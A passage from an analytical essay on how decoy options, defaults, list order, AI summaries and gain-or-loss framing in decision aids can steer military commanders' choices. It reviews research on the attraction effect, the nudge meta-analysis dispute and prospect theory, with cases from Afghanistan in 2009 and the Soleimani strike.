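Staff procedure requires plans to be distinguishable, so the clumsy assault should be rejected because it resembles the assault. The all-out assault is clearly distinct, so it stays on the list if the staff considers 90 deaths acceptable. A careful human staff is therefore more likely to produce compromise decoys than attraction decoys. Software that generates many similar plans could put slightly worse copies of one plan on the list without anyone intending it.

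### Decoys in tables, pictures and tastes

For three decades, researchers repeatedly found the attraction effect, mostly in choices between products described in small tables of numbers. Frederick and colleagues suspected that the tables were responsible. They ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one feature of the options without relying on a number. Each study had between 68 and 681 participants, who chose among drinks, fruit, jelly beans, hotel rooms shown in photographs or apartments with different views.

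None of the 19 studies produced an attraction effect. The only statistically significant change was in the opposite direction, when adding a spring water with a repulsive name to a choice between two bottled waters reduced the share choosing the ordinary spring water from 70 to 52 percent.

Their experiments with gambles isolate the cause better, because they kept the options the same and changed only the display. In one, 507 people chose between a 73 percent chance of winning $197 and a 28 percent chance of winning $516. Some also saw a decoy, a 23 percent chance of $507, which is worse than the $516 gamble in both probability and payoff. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy doubled the share choosing the $516 gamble, from 14 to 28 percent. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 24 percent without the decoy and 26 percent with it.

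A second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, gave almost the same result. Adding the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 21 to 37 percent with numbers, but only from 34 to 35 percent with wheels. However, the wheels also raised that share by 10 to 13 percentage points when no decoy was present, so a display that removes one influence can introduce another of about the same size.

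Frederick and colleagues reproduced an earlier attraction effect with products that had both numerical ratings and verbal descriptions. The effect disappeared only when they removed the numbers. One of their results fits this account less well, because people who estimated the probabilities on the wheels before choosing, and so had numbers in mind, still showed no attraction effect.

In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood et al. (2013) argue that such effects are fundamental to decision making and not peculiar to shopping. Frederick and colleagues tried to replicate that result and four others that used less stylised options, and failed each time. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023) says that the attraction effect once seemed large and replicable, but that its scope is now in doubt.

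One proposed resolution is that many visual experiments used poor decoys. *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making* reports only a weak, non-significant effect in the traditional test with rectangles of different sizes. Its results suggest that the effect is stronger when the decoy is more clearly worse than the option it resembles but not worse than the other one. On this account, the effect can occur with pictures, but they can make this relation hard to see.

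This dispute gives military planners little reason to dismiss the attraction effect. The doubts concern experiments that used drinks, photographs and shapes. A staff's decision matrix is a table of numbers, the format in which the effect is best established. Showing a map or a wargame replay might weaken the effect, but probably not if the matrix stays on the screen beside it. However, the experiments involved picnickers, students and online panels choosing small or imaginary prizes.

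### A test with military questions

*Elicitation of Cognitive Biases in Military Decision-Making Contexts* (Livingston, Decker and colleagues, 2025) reports a US Naval Research Laboratory study that came closer to the decisions a headquarters makes. Participants answered three sets of questions, one each for the attraction effect, the compromise effect and zero-risk bias. Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating one risk completely even when another choice does more good overall. The researchers varied the order of the sets and added graphs to some of the questions. They discarded answers from anyone who appeared to read faster than 1,000 words a minute.

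One attraction question asked participants to choose a computer network for their group:

- 10 gigabits per second with a 0.8 percent security risk
- 40 gigabits per second with a 2.5 percent security risk
- 35 gigabits per second with a 2.8 percent security risk

The 35-gigabit network is the decoy because it is both slower and riskier than the 40-gigabit one. In a zero-risk question, a sandstorm was about to hit two bases with too few protective covers for all the tanks. Two of the plans would each lose 10 tanks in total. The third would save every tank at one base but lose 12 at the other. The compromise example was less military and was about renting vans and buses.

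On the attraction questions, participants who disliked graphs made the choice the researchers associated with the bias 61.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for those who were neutral about graphs and 73.5 percent for those who liked them. The difference between the three groups was statistically significant (p < 0.039). So was the difference between people who reported different strategies, such as going with their gut or looking at a single feature.

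These high rates do not measure the decoy's effect, because the slides report no comparison group that chose between only two networks. Most people may have wanted a fast network even without the decoy. In the gambles that Frederick and colleagues used, only 28 percent chose the favoured option with the decoy present, but that was twice the share without it. The laboratory claims only "some success in eliciting biases" and says that many choices, but not a majority, pointed to them. That fits the attraction rates only if it refers to all three biases together.

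The compromise results have the same weakness, although participants' explanations are suggestive. On 33.6 percent of trials, they said they had looked for a balance or picked the middle option.

Adding graphs had no detectable effect on any of the three biases, and neither did participants' gender or education. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check an intuitive but wrong answer, did not predict the attraction or compromise choices, contrary to an earlier study. However, people who gave more intuitive wrong answers on the test chose the zero-risk option more often. The reported statistics imply a sample of roughly 60 people, too few to rule out modest effects. The slides do not include the number of participants, if any, who were serving officers.

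### Three cases from Washington

The best-documented disputes over military option lists involve presidents, who choose as commander-in-chief from what the Pentagon and other departments send them. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser and secretary of state, described how departments write these lists in memoir passages that appear in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*. He wrote that a typical department, if forced to offer choices, puts its preferred policy between two absurd ones, and that an ignorant president could satisfy the departments by "blindly choosing Option Two" every time.

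Kissinger was describing lists in which straw men make the middle option look like a compromise. He also saw the danger of offering only one option. He wrote that Eisenhower had no workable alternative if he rejected the agreed recommendation, much like the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Kissinger was generalising as an insider who competed with the departments for influence over the president. He does not count how many lists fitted the pattern or how often presidents chose the middle option.

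The 2009 decision on troops for Afghanistan has left a fuller record. Brand (2013), in *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign*, gives an account by the command's own historian. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander in Afghanistan, had six force options in August. By late September he had cut them to three:

- about 11,000 trainers and supporting troops, with a high risk of failure
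- those troops and four brigades, about 43,000 in all, with a moderate risk
- those troops and eight brigades, with a risk that would fall from moderate to low over three years

McChrystal recommended the four-brigade plan, whose size the press rounded to 40,000 troops. According to ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops*, a source called this the "middle" option and said the smallest was to send no more troops.

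The eight-brigade plan looks like a compromise decoy. Almost none of the planners thought it was politically possible. Supply routes could handle only about one new brigade every three months, so the eight-brigade and four-brigade plans were identical for the first year. McChrystal believed he had 12 to 18 months to show progress, which left little time for the two plans to differ.

Brand gives a more innocent reason for including it. The planners had calculated that a fully resourced campaign needed 480,000 counterinsurgents in all, and the four-brigade plan fell far short of that. General David Petraeus, McChrystal's superior, suggested a larger option that would better fit the label "fully resourced". The planners also felt it was not their place to omit a legitimate plan because it required too much. An option included in good faith could still have made 43,000 look moderate. It could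 also have made 43,000 look less moderate, since Brand wonders whether including it was worth the "sticker shock" in Washington.

By November the White House was considering four options, all keeping some elements of counterinsurgency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options*. At a meeting on 11 November, President Obama told his military advisers, "You have given me one option." Woodward (2010), in *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan*, reports that everyone had agreed two of the options were not close to feasible, and that the other two were variations on 40,000 troops. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that they had tried to present a range of options, and later explained that he "didn't see any other path."

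Vice President Biden and General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, had worked on another plan, a "hybrid option" with 20,000 more troops and a narrower mission. Outside the Beltway's *Woodward* quotes Mullen's response to Cartwright: "We're not providing that." This is the clearest instance of deliberate omission in the three cases, but it does not show whether Mullen was wrong about the plan's merits. McChrystal's team had reached totals of about 40,000 and 45,000 by two separate methods, and a senior officer could honestly believe that 20,000 would fail.

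Obama had the options he was offered changed, which the simple model rules out. The Star-Bulletin's *Inside the Situation Room* (2009) describes how he held up a chart of the planned deployment and told his advisers, "I want this pushed to the left", so that troops would arrive and leave sooner. He then sent 30,000 troops, on terms he dictated in a six-page document. He had spent two months asking for alternatives and had senior advisers who disagreed with the military leadership. A commander in the field with one decision aid may have neither that much time nor rival advisers.

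Woodward based *Obama's Wars* on meeting notes and accounts from more than 100 people, so its record of who said what is fairly good. But it cannot show what Obama would have chosen if the hybrid option had been on the list from the start.

An American drone killed Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020. He commanded the Quds Force, which runs Iran's military operations abroad. *Qassem Soleimani death*, a New York Times report syndicated by Firstpost, describes how Pentagon officials had added the extreme option of killing him to the list they gave President Trump after a rocket attack in Iraq, "mainly to make other options seem reasonable," and didn't expect Trump to choose it. The report adds that the Pentagon had often offered presidents improbable options for this purpose since 2001. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called some of the report's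 characterisations false without identifying which.

Later accounts cast doubt on the decoy story. Five current and former officials told NBC News that Trump had authorised the killing seven months earlier if Iranian aggression killed an American, though he would still have to approve the specific operation. The rocket attack had killed an American contractor, which would explain why the option was offered even if nobody meant it as a decoy. The officials also said that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had made clear to Trump that he favoured the strike.

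Middle East Transparent's *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran's ruthless general* reproduces the account of General Kenneth McKenzie, who then headed US Central Command. McKenzie had asked about a plan to strike Soleimani soon after taking command in March 2019. When the rocket attack came, he sent Washington a list that included Soleimani, although he preferred to hit an Iraqi militia's supply sites. He also forwarded targets in Yemen, the Red Sea and southern Iran without recommending them. Because he knew Trump "remained very interested in Soleimani", he wrote a separate paper on the risks of killing him, but did not advise against it. In a 2024 interview with Schifrin and Sagalyn, *Former CENTCOM head's new book reflects on leading most active command*, he went further and agreed that he had recommended the strike.

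The decoy explanation therefore rests on claims by unnamed officials, and the men who prepared and presented the options appear to have taken the strike seriously. Some of those officials may still have hoped that the strike would make the other targets look moderate. If so, the plan failed, because the decision-maker chose the strike instead of one of those targets.

Friend, Karlin and Schulman argue in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* that bad military options should not reach any president's desk. This is sound advice for options included only to pad the list. It is harder to apply when the president has already shown interest in an option, because staff who withheld it would be substituting their own judgement for the president's.

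## Recommended options, defaults and the order of the list

One plan on the list can have an advantage over the others. A staff or a decision aid can mark it as the best, tick it in advance on the approval form, write the order for it before anyone has approved it, or put it at the top of the list. These methods work in different ways, and researchers have studied some far more than others, but people often call them all defaults. Strictly, a default is the option that is already filled in or that takes effect if the decision-maker does nothing.

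### What happens if the commander does nothing

Imagine a decision aid that favours a river crossing over a road attack and an air landing. It could promote the crossing through:

- a recommendation, where the aid marks the crossing as the best plan and the commander still has to pick one;
- a pre-selected option, where the approval form opens with the crossing already ticked;
- a pre-drafted order, where the aid has written the full order for the crossing and the commander only has to sign it;
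- a veto arrangement, where the crossing goes ahead at a set time unless the commander stops it.

If the commander ignores the screen, only the veto arrangement sends troops across the river. The ticked box takes effect when a commander submits the form without changing it, so it is also a default. The pre-drafted order is not a default, because no troops move without a signature. But it makes the crossing much quicker to launch than the road attack, for which someone still has to write an order. The recommendation leaves all three plans equally easy to choose.

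Army staffs write the order last, but software that drafts one in seconds removes the practical reason for waiting. If the software drafts an order only for the plan it recommends, that plan also becomes easier to launch than the others. Drafting an order for every plan on the list avoids this.

A veto arrangement changes what happens even if it doesn't affect anyone's judgement. Suppose a targeting system nominates 100 strikes in a day, and a commander has time to review 60 and refuses one in ten of those. If every strike needs approval, 54 go ahead. If every strike proceeds unless the commander vetoes it, 94 go ahead, including 40 that nobody reviewed. Assuming the unreviewed strikes are like the others, the commander would have refused four of them and approved 36. Under the approval rule, those 36 strikes never happen. That loss can be decisive in defence against incoming missiles, where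 a late answer is as bad as a refusal.

A commander who always had time to answer would get the same result under either rule. The Department of War's assurance about Agent Network rules out a veto arrangement for strikes, but not a box that is already ticked or an order ready to sign.

### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, draw on earlier research to describe three ways a default can work. Endorsement means people take the default as advice from whoever set it. Ease means keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. Endowment means people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

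Applied to a commander's choice, the definitions suggest the following pattern.

| Arrangement | Endorsement | Ease | Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Yes | No | Little or none |
| Pre-selected option | If it looks like advice | Slightly | Yes |
| Pre-drafted order | If it looks like advice | Strongly | Partly |
| Veto arrangement | If it looks like advice | Strongly | Yes |

An endorsement deserves some weight if it reflects an adviser's judgement, but not if the software simply preselects whichever plan it generated first. Accepting the default to save effort can be sensible when the plans are close in merit and the enemy is moving. Endowment, or favouring the default because it seems to be the status quo, is harder to justify, since none of the plans is really the status quo before the operation starts. Yet a label may be enough to create that impression. Jachimowicz and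 colleagues cite an experiment in which arbitrarily calling a policy the "status quo" made people like it more. They also cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice, which suggests that endorsement would have less influence on a commander who distrusts the software.

### How much defaults change choices

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out version of a choice, in which people got the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version, in which they had to ask for it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 sets with a yes-or-no outcome, people took the option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default.

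That figure compares a default of "yes" with a default of "no". Jachimowicz and colleagues left out studies that compared a default with a forced choice, in which people have to pick an option and none is preselected. If the two defaults have equal and opposite effects, each accounts for about half of the 27 points, so preselecting one plan on a form that would otherwise be blank might move choices by about 14 points.

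The results also varied widely. In 46 of the 58 cases the default had a clear positive effect, in ten it had no clear effect, and in the other two, people chose the option less often when it was the default. Chance explains only about 2 percent of this variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices, such as whether to take green energy. None of the three main categories (consumer, environmental and health choices) is much like a choice between battle plans.

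To find out which channels mattered, two raters judged how strongly each study's design would trigger each one. Effects were 0.32 larger for each point a study scored on endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2. They were 0.31 larger where the raters thought endowment played a role, although that result weakened under a stricter analysis. Ease made no detectable difference.

The result for ease offers little reassurance about pre-drafted orders, because the experiments rarely varied how hard it was to switch and so could hardly have detected whether it matters. Outside the laboratory, the difficulty of switching can vary widely. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Writing a new operation order is more like getting a statement notarised than ticking a box. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework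 of nudge and sludge* (2023) also suggests that effort matters. Making an option less convenient had an average effect of 0.67, though this is based on only five results. Making one more convenient had an average effect of 1.18, but this is based on three results that varied so much that the true average could be zero.

### The dispute over nudges in general

Defaults are one kind of nudge, and in 2022 the research on nudges drew serious criticism. The criticism focused on *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of more than 200 studies with over two million participants. Mertens and colleagues first estimated the average effect at 0.45 and later corrected it to 0.43. Their first estimate for defaults alone was 0.62. The results varied so much that they expected about 15 percent of nudges to backfire.

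They also found signs of publication bias. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, as would happen if researchers published the small studies that succeeded but not the ones that failed. The average of the published results would then be too high.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data. It ran many statistical models of how publication bias might work and gave more weight to those that predicted the data well. The estimated average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. In the main analysis, the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges have an average effect, so they support neither conclusion. The title is accurate but easy to misread as a finding that nudges have no effect.

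Their results were more favourable for "structure" nudges, which include defaults and other changes to how options are arranged. The corrected average was 0.12, and the evidence was again inconclusive. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. The range around each estimate starts at zero and extends beyond 0.4.

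Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their pessimism, but they cite only the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so their endorsement adds no new data.

In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) rejected both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the studies with the most extreme results. The largest effect on food choices, 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when portions were 50% larger. The smallest, −0.24, came from an imaginary restaurant menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The average of the two, 1.42, would not help anyone planning either change. The researcher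 behind the pasta study told them that it had not involved a nudge.

Simmons and colleagues also think that an average of zero is implausible. Some nudges, including defaults, plainly have large effects, so others would have to backfire just as badly for the average to be zero. They suspect that publication bias can even make the average effect look smaller than it is, because few researchers bother to publish another demonstration that defaults work. In the studies collected by Jachimowicz and colleagues, a standard test suggested that eight with larger effects were missing, and adjusting for them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. However, such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

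Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains how the corrected average could be misleading. Ninety-one percent of the effects in the data are positive. The correction models assume that the true effects follow a bell curve. A curve centered near zero implies almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, so the models attribute the shortage of harmful results to studies going unpublished. But the published results would look the same if the true effects were a mixture of many tiny effects, a few large ones and hardly any negative ones.

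Replication Index adds that in the model used by Maier and colleagues, the positive true effects still average 0.26. This is little evidence that nudges usually work, because a bell curve centred on zero with that model's reported standard deviation of 0.3 would have a positive half averaging 0.24. The figure does show that nudges differ from one another, as Maier and colleagues had already said.

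A later second-order meta-analysis, *Assessing nudge impact* (Hu and colleagues, 2025), pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that the average effect in this analysis was 0.27, or 0.29 after one correction for publication bias and 0.004 after another that targets the inflated results of small studies. Hu and colleagues warn that the second correction may correct too much and that flaws in the underlying studies also affect their own result. Pooling more studies has not settled the size of the average effect, because two reasonable corrections give such different estimates.

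*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered an even wider range of interventions, including financial incentives and training. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. It was still clearly above zero, but it combined such different interventions that it is of little use for estimating the effect of any particular one.

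### What remains for defaults

Estimates that cover defaults, alone or with similar nudges, are consistently higher than those for nudges as a whole.

| Source | What it averages | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 |
| Mertens and colleagues, first version | Defaults | 0.62 |
| *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* | Defaults (14 results) | 0.58 |
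| Hu and colleagues | Structure nudges | 0.40 |
| Maier and colleagues | Structure nudges, corrected for bias | 0.12 or 0.23 |

If people would otherwise split evenly on a yes-or-no choice, an effect of 0.68 is roughly the difference between 33 and 67 percent. An effect of 0.23 is the difference between 44 and 56 percent, and 0.12 between 47 and 53 percent.

The top three figures probably draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The bottom row mixes defaults with other changes, so it does not show that defaults have a small effect. It is reasonable to conclude that defaults often change choices and that nobody can predict by how much in a new setting. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that trials by government nudge units raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals, but that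 almost none of the government trials tested a default. They therefore add little evidence about the effect of defaults.

A commander with a firm view of the plans should be less affected by a nudge. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which a nudge's effect depended on whether people already wanted the option it favoured. Knowing about the nudge seems to offer little protection. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, which pooled 117 effects from 23 publications, found that people followed nudges somewhat more when researchers disclosed them, possibly because disclosure makes a default look more like honest advice.

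Professional training does not remove the effect either, at least among doctors. Simmons and colleagues mention a study in which defaults had large effects on whether doctors prescribed generic drugs. That is an easy case for a default, because generic and branded versions of a drug differ little, whereas two battle plans can differ in who dies. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) pooled 37 studies of nudges of all kinds that encouraged clinicians to talk to patients about the aims of their treatment. The nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of such a talk, but a new study could be expected to find anything from well under half the original odds to nearly 47 times them. The reviewers also had concerns about bias in every randomised trial.

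None of this measures how a recommendation affects a commander, even though staff procedure requires a recommendation. The link between endorsement and larger default effects is only indirect evidence, because every study in that analysis also involved an actual default. A direct test would give officers identical plans with identical scores and mark one at random as "recommended". Any extra support for the marked plan would be steering if the officers knew the mark was random, because the mark would then carry no information. If they did not know, part of the extra support would be sensible deference to an adviser.

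### First and last places on a list

Even if no plan is marked as recommended or pre-selected, one has to be listed first. A plan listed early is more likely to be chosen if the commander reads down the list and stops at the first plan that is good enough. Suppose each of three plans has an independent 50 percent chance of meeting the commander's standard. The commander then picks the first plan 50 percent of the time, the second 25 percent and the third 12.5 percent. In the remaining 12.5 percent of cases, no plan is good enough. Reversing the list would give the last plan the first plan's advantage, although the plans are the same. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe a similar shortcut for defaults, in which people only check whether the pre-selected option satisfies them.

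A late place on the list could instead help a plan get chosen if the staff briefs the plans aloud and the commander has to remember them, because the last plan is the freshest in memory. This would matter less on a slide that shows all the plans side by side. Because this effect works against the advantage of an early place, a result from written lists may not carry over to a spoken briefing.

The effect of an option's position in a list is hard to study because position usually changes along with something else. In the menu experiment that Simmons and colleagues criticised, the original menu had a vegetarian dish at the top, while the new one put both vegetarian dishes in a separate section at the end. Fewer people ordered them, but either the separate section or the position at the bottom could have been the cause. The researchers later repeated the experiment with the order balanced and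 still found an effect in the same direction, so the section itself apparently puts people off, though it is unclear how much the position contributed.

Most decision aids sort plans by score, so the top place is a kind of recommendation, and a commander who picks the top plan may simply be using the score. This is a problem when the scores are close, because a ranked list without scores looks the same whether the top two plans are one point apart or fifty. A small change in one weight can also swap a close pair, as in the staff's decision matrix. If the aid uses a language model, the order in which the model receives the plans may also affect its output.

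When a queue of targets is too long to review in full, its order can affect which targets are struck. A commander who has time to review only 60 of 100 nominated strikes never considers the last 40. Those 40 strikes don't happen if each one needs the commander's approval, but they go ahead without review if strikes proceed unless the commander vetoes them.

### Machine output before or after the evidence

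The order in which people read a machine's conclusion and the material behind it also matters. A commander can read an aid's summary before or after the intelligence reports. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order in online shopping by asking 278 Americans to judge four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale three times: after reading the seller's description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and after reading the other.

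The summaries came from Amazon. For each product, the researchers made a positive and a negative version by reversing only the judgements, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use". Every participant saw all four combinations of positive and negative summaries and reviews. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the summary first every time or the reviews first every time.

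On average the summary moved people's attitude to a product by 0.64 points in its own direction. It had more than twice as much influence when it came before the reviews, and negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. The coefficients that Wang and colleagues report imply these shifts for a person whose previous rating was average:

| Position of the AI summary | Shift towards a negative summary | Shift towards a positive summary |
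|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 1.48 points | 0.30 points |
| After the reviews | 0.62 points | 0.16 points |

The figures for positive summaries may be low partly because the product descriptions left people little room to become more enthusiastic. Customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two sources disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as anchoring, a term more often used for the pull of a number on later estimates. Part of the result could also arise without any bias. Someone who has just read the reviews learns little from a summary of them, and so has less reason to change their mind, while reviews read after a summary still add detail. The analysis also measures how far people's ratings moved at each step. It does not compare the final ratings of people who saw the same material in opposite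 orders, which would show whether the order steered them. People who started with a negative summary might have moved further down and then further back up, and finished with the same rating as people who read the reviews first.

Participants were not very good at recognising the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28 percent. A commander could therefore sincerely believe that the aid's summary made no difference when it did.

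A shopping experiment is limited evidence about military command, especially since the participants had nothing at stake and the edited summaries were blunter than real ones. But the participants all went on to read the reviews, which could correct a bad first impression, and commanders may not read the underlying reports. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary above their search results were less likely to click on the links below it. A commander with minutes to decide may likewise stop at the summary.

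## Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes people's choices, as when a lung cancer treatment is described by its survival rate instead of its death rate. The best-known example involves 600 lives and is easy to adapt into a choice between two military plans.

Suppose the enemy has surrounded a garrison of 600 soldiers, all of whom will die if nobody acts. Trucks on a back road are certain to bring out 200. A breakout has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. A decision aid could describe these plans in two ways:

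- By survivors: the trucks save 200 soldiers, while the breakout has a one-third chance of saving 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.
- By deaths: with the trucks 400 soldiers die, while with the breakout there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 die.

The outcomes are the same in both versions, and each plan saves 200 soldiers on average. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students these numbers in a story about a disease. Of the 152 who read about lives saved, 72 percent chose the sure option, compared with 22 percent of the 155 who read about deaths. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

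*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that the effect persists even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People shown their conflicting answers were typically puzzled. They still wanted the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent.

### Prospect theory

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, the state of affairs they treat as neutral, rather than as final totals. In the survivors version of the garrison problem, the reference point is 600 dead, so each soldier who gets out counts as a gain. In the deaths version, the reference point is no deaths, so each death counts as a loss.

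Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the idea. If *x* is the size of a gain or loss, its value is:

v(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

v(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional life saved adds a little less value than the one before. Saving 600 soldiers is worth about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, not three times. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. In the 1992 experiment, the typical participant would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they had an equal chance of winning about $202.

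People also treat probabilities unevenly. The theory replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight:

w(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*)

Here *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5 percent chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.13, and a 95 percent chance has a weight of only 0.79. A certain outcome has a weight of 1.

A plan's score is the value of its outcome multiplied by the decision weight. For the garrison, the scores are:

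| Description | Trucks | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers saved | v(200) = 106 | 0.336 × v(600) = 94 |
| Soldiers lost | v(−400) = −439 | 0.564 × v(−600) = −353 |

The truck plan ranks first in the top row and the breakout plan ranks first in the bottom row, although the plans are the same in both rows. Scores are comparable only within a row.

Loss aversion doesn't cause this reversal, because the 2.25 multiplies both scores in the bottom row and leaves their order unchanged. In the top row, the order comes almost entirely from the bend in the value function, since the weight of 0.336 is very close to the true one-third. In the bottom row, the bend makes 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400. The weighting also lowers the two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 0.56, which makes the breakout look even better.

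The reversal also depends on the odds. Suppose the breakout has only a 5 percent chance of saving all 600, and the trucks can save 30. The formulas now give the breakout the higher value in both versions, at 37 against 20 for soldiers saved and −532 against −599 for soldiers lost. In general, the theory predicts that people avoid risk when gains are likely or losses are unlikely, and take risks when gains are unlikely or losses are likely. Tversky and Kahneman observed this full pattern in 22 of their 25 participants. The wording should therefore matter less when one plan is a long shot, because people tend to choose it either way.

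These parameters are medians from 25 graduate students choosing between sums of money. They help show which way a description shifts a choice, but they don't measure how much any commander values a life.

### Baselines on a commander's screen

A decision aid can set a reference point without any emotive wording, simply by showing a number as a change from a baseline. Suppose 60 soldiers died last week, the approved plan allowed for 20 deaths this week, and the staff expects 100 if the unit stays where it is. The commander has to choose between a cautious plan that will cost 40 lives and a bold one with even chances of costing 20 or 60. The 1992 formulas give these scores:

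| Baseline | Cautious plan as displayed | Bold plan as displayed | Cautious score | Bold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week (60) | 20 fewer deaths | 40 fewer, or no change | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Approved plan (20) | 20 more deaths | no change, or 40 more | −31.4 | −26.2 |
| No action (100) | 60 fewer deaths | 80 fewer, or 40 fewer | 36.7 | 34.8 |
| None (0) | 40 deaths | 20 deaths, or 60 | −57.8 | −54.6 |

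(When both outcomes fall on the same side of the baseline, the theory gives the more extreme one its decision weight and the milder one the remainder.)

Commanders choose the cautious plan if the screen compares deaths with last week's toll or with the toll expected from doing nothing, and the bold plan if it compares them with the toll expected under the approved plan. They also choose the bold plan if the screen shows a plain count of deaths, because the implied baseline is then zero deaths, so leaving out the comparison doesn't make the display neutral.

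Each of these baselines is defensible. Comparing with no action shows what a plan achieves, and comparing with the approved plan shows whether the operation is on course. The danger is that a developer picks one for convenience, or that the software switches between them from one briefing to the next. Kahneman and Tversky similarly asked whether people should judge a public health policy by deaths from all causes, from disease or from the disease in question. A commander could count deaths in the operation, the campaign or the whole war.

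However, the commander may not adopt the baseline on the screen. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) attribute a person's frame partly to how the problem is worded and partly to the person's own norms, habits and character. In their example, a gambler who has lost $140 at the racetrack is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. If the gambler's reference point is the present moment, the bet offers a gain of $140 against a loss of $10. If it is the start of the day, the bet offers a chance to break even, which makes the risk more tempting. Bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. Similarly, an officer who has been losing ground since dawn might judge a counterattack by whether it regains the line held that morning, even if the screen shows a different baseline.

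Roblyer (2009) applied this idea to targeting with a model that predicts people will weigh the same military benefit and the same civilian casualties differently depending on whether they are winning or losing the conflict. He designed two experiments with military officers and defence civilians to test it. If the model is right, part of the frame comes from the state of the war, and rewording the target's description would not remove it. An aid could strengthen that frame, such as by opening every nomination with a map of lost territory.

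### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

Researchers use the word "framing" for several different manipulations, and evidence for one doesn't carry over to the others. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, distinguished three:

- Risky-choice framing describes a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses, as in the garrison problem.
- Attribute framing describes one feature of a single thing positively or negatively, such as a drone with a "90 percent success rate" or a "10 percent failure rate".
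- Goal framing stresses either the benefit of acting or the harm that acting would avoid, such as "striking the bridge will keep the town safe" or "unless you strike the bridge, you will lose the town".

Attribute framing does not require a gamble, so it can affect almost any line of a briefing. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* reports an experiment in which people chose between two drugs after reading how often research findings had replicated. When a 92 percent replication rate was described in terms of successes, 93 percent of people favoured one of the drugs, but only 42 percent did when the same rate was described in terms of failures. Giving rates in the form "4 of 10" instead of as percentages left a similar gap, with 82 and 36 percent favouring the drug. With the failure wording, support for the drug did not rise with the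 replication rate. It was 54 percent at a rate of 8 percent and 42 percent at a rate of 92 percent. Some readers may have misread the failure figure, and a busy commander could make the same mistake.

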